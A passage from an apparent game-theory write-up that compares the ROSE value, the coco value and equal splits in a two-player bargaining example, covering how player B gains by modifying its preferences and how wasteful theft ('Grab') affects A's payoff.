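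B can still gain by changing its preferences. If it makes itself value harming A at 6, its best payoff rises from 5 to 6 and the ROSE value becomes (14, 6). By its original preferences, B gains 1, compared with 2 when the fallback is an equilibrium and 1.5 under the coco value.

How much the dispute over Grab matters depends on how wasteful the theft is. In the running example, B gains 1 by grabbing and A loses 3. Allowing Grab lowers A's final payoff by 2 with an equal split and by 1 under the ROSE value. If B could instead take A's 3 units without waste, giving (3, 7), allowing the theft would lower A's final payoff by 3 under either rule, from 11 to 8 with an equal split and from 16 to 13 under the ROSE value. Under the ROSE value, damage that doesn't benefit B doesn't lower A's final payoff, but when B can keep everything it takes, who owns the goods matters as much as it does with an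 equal split.
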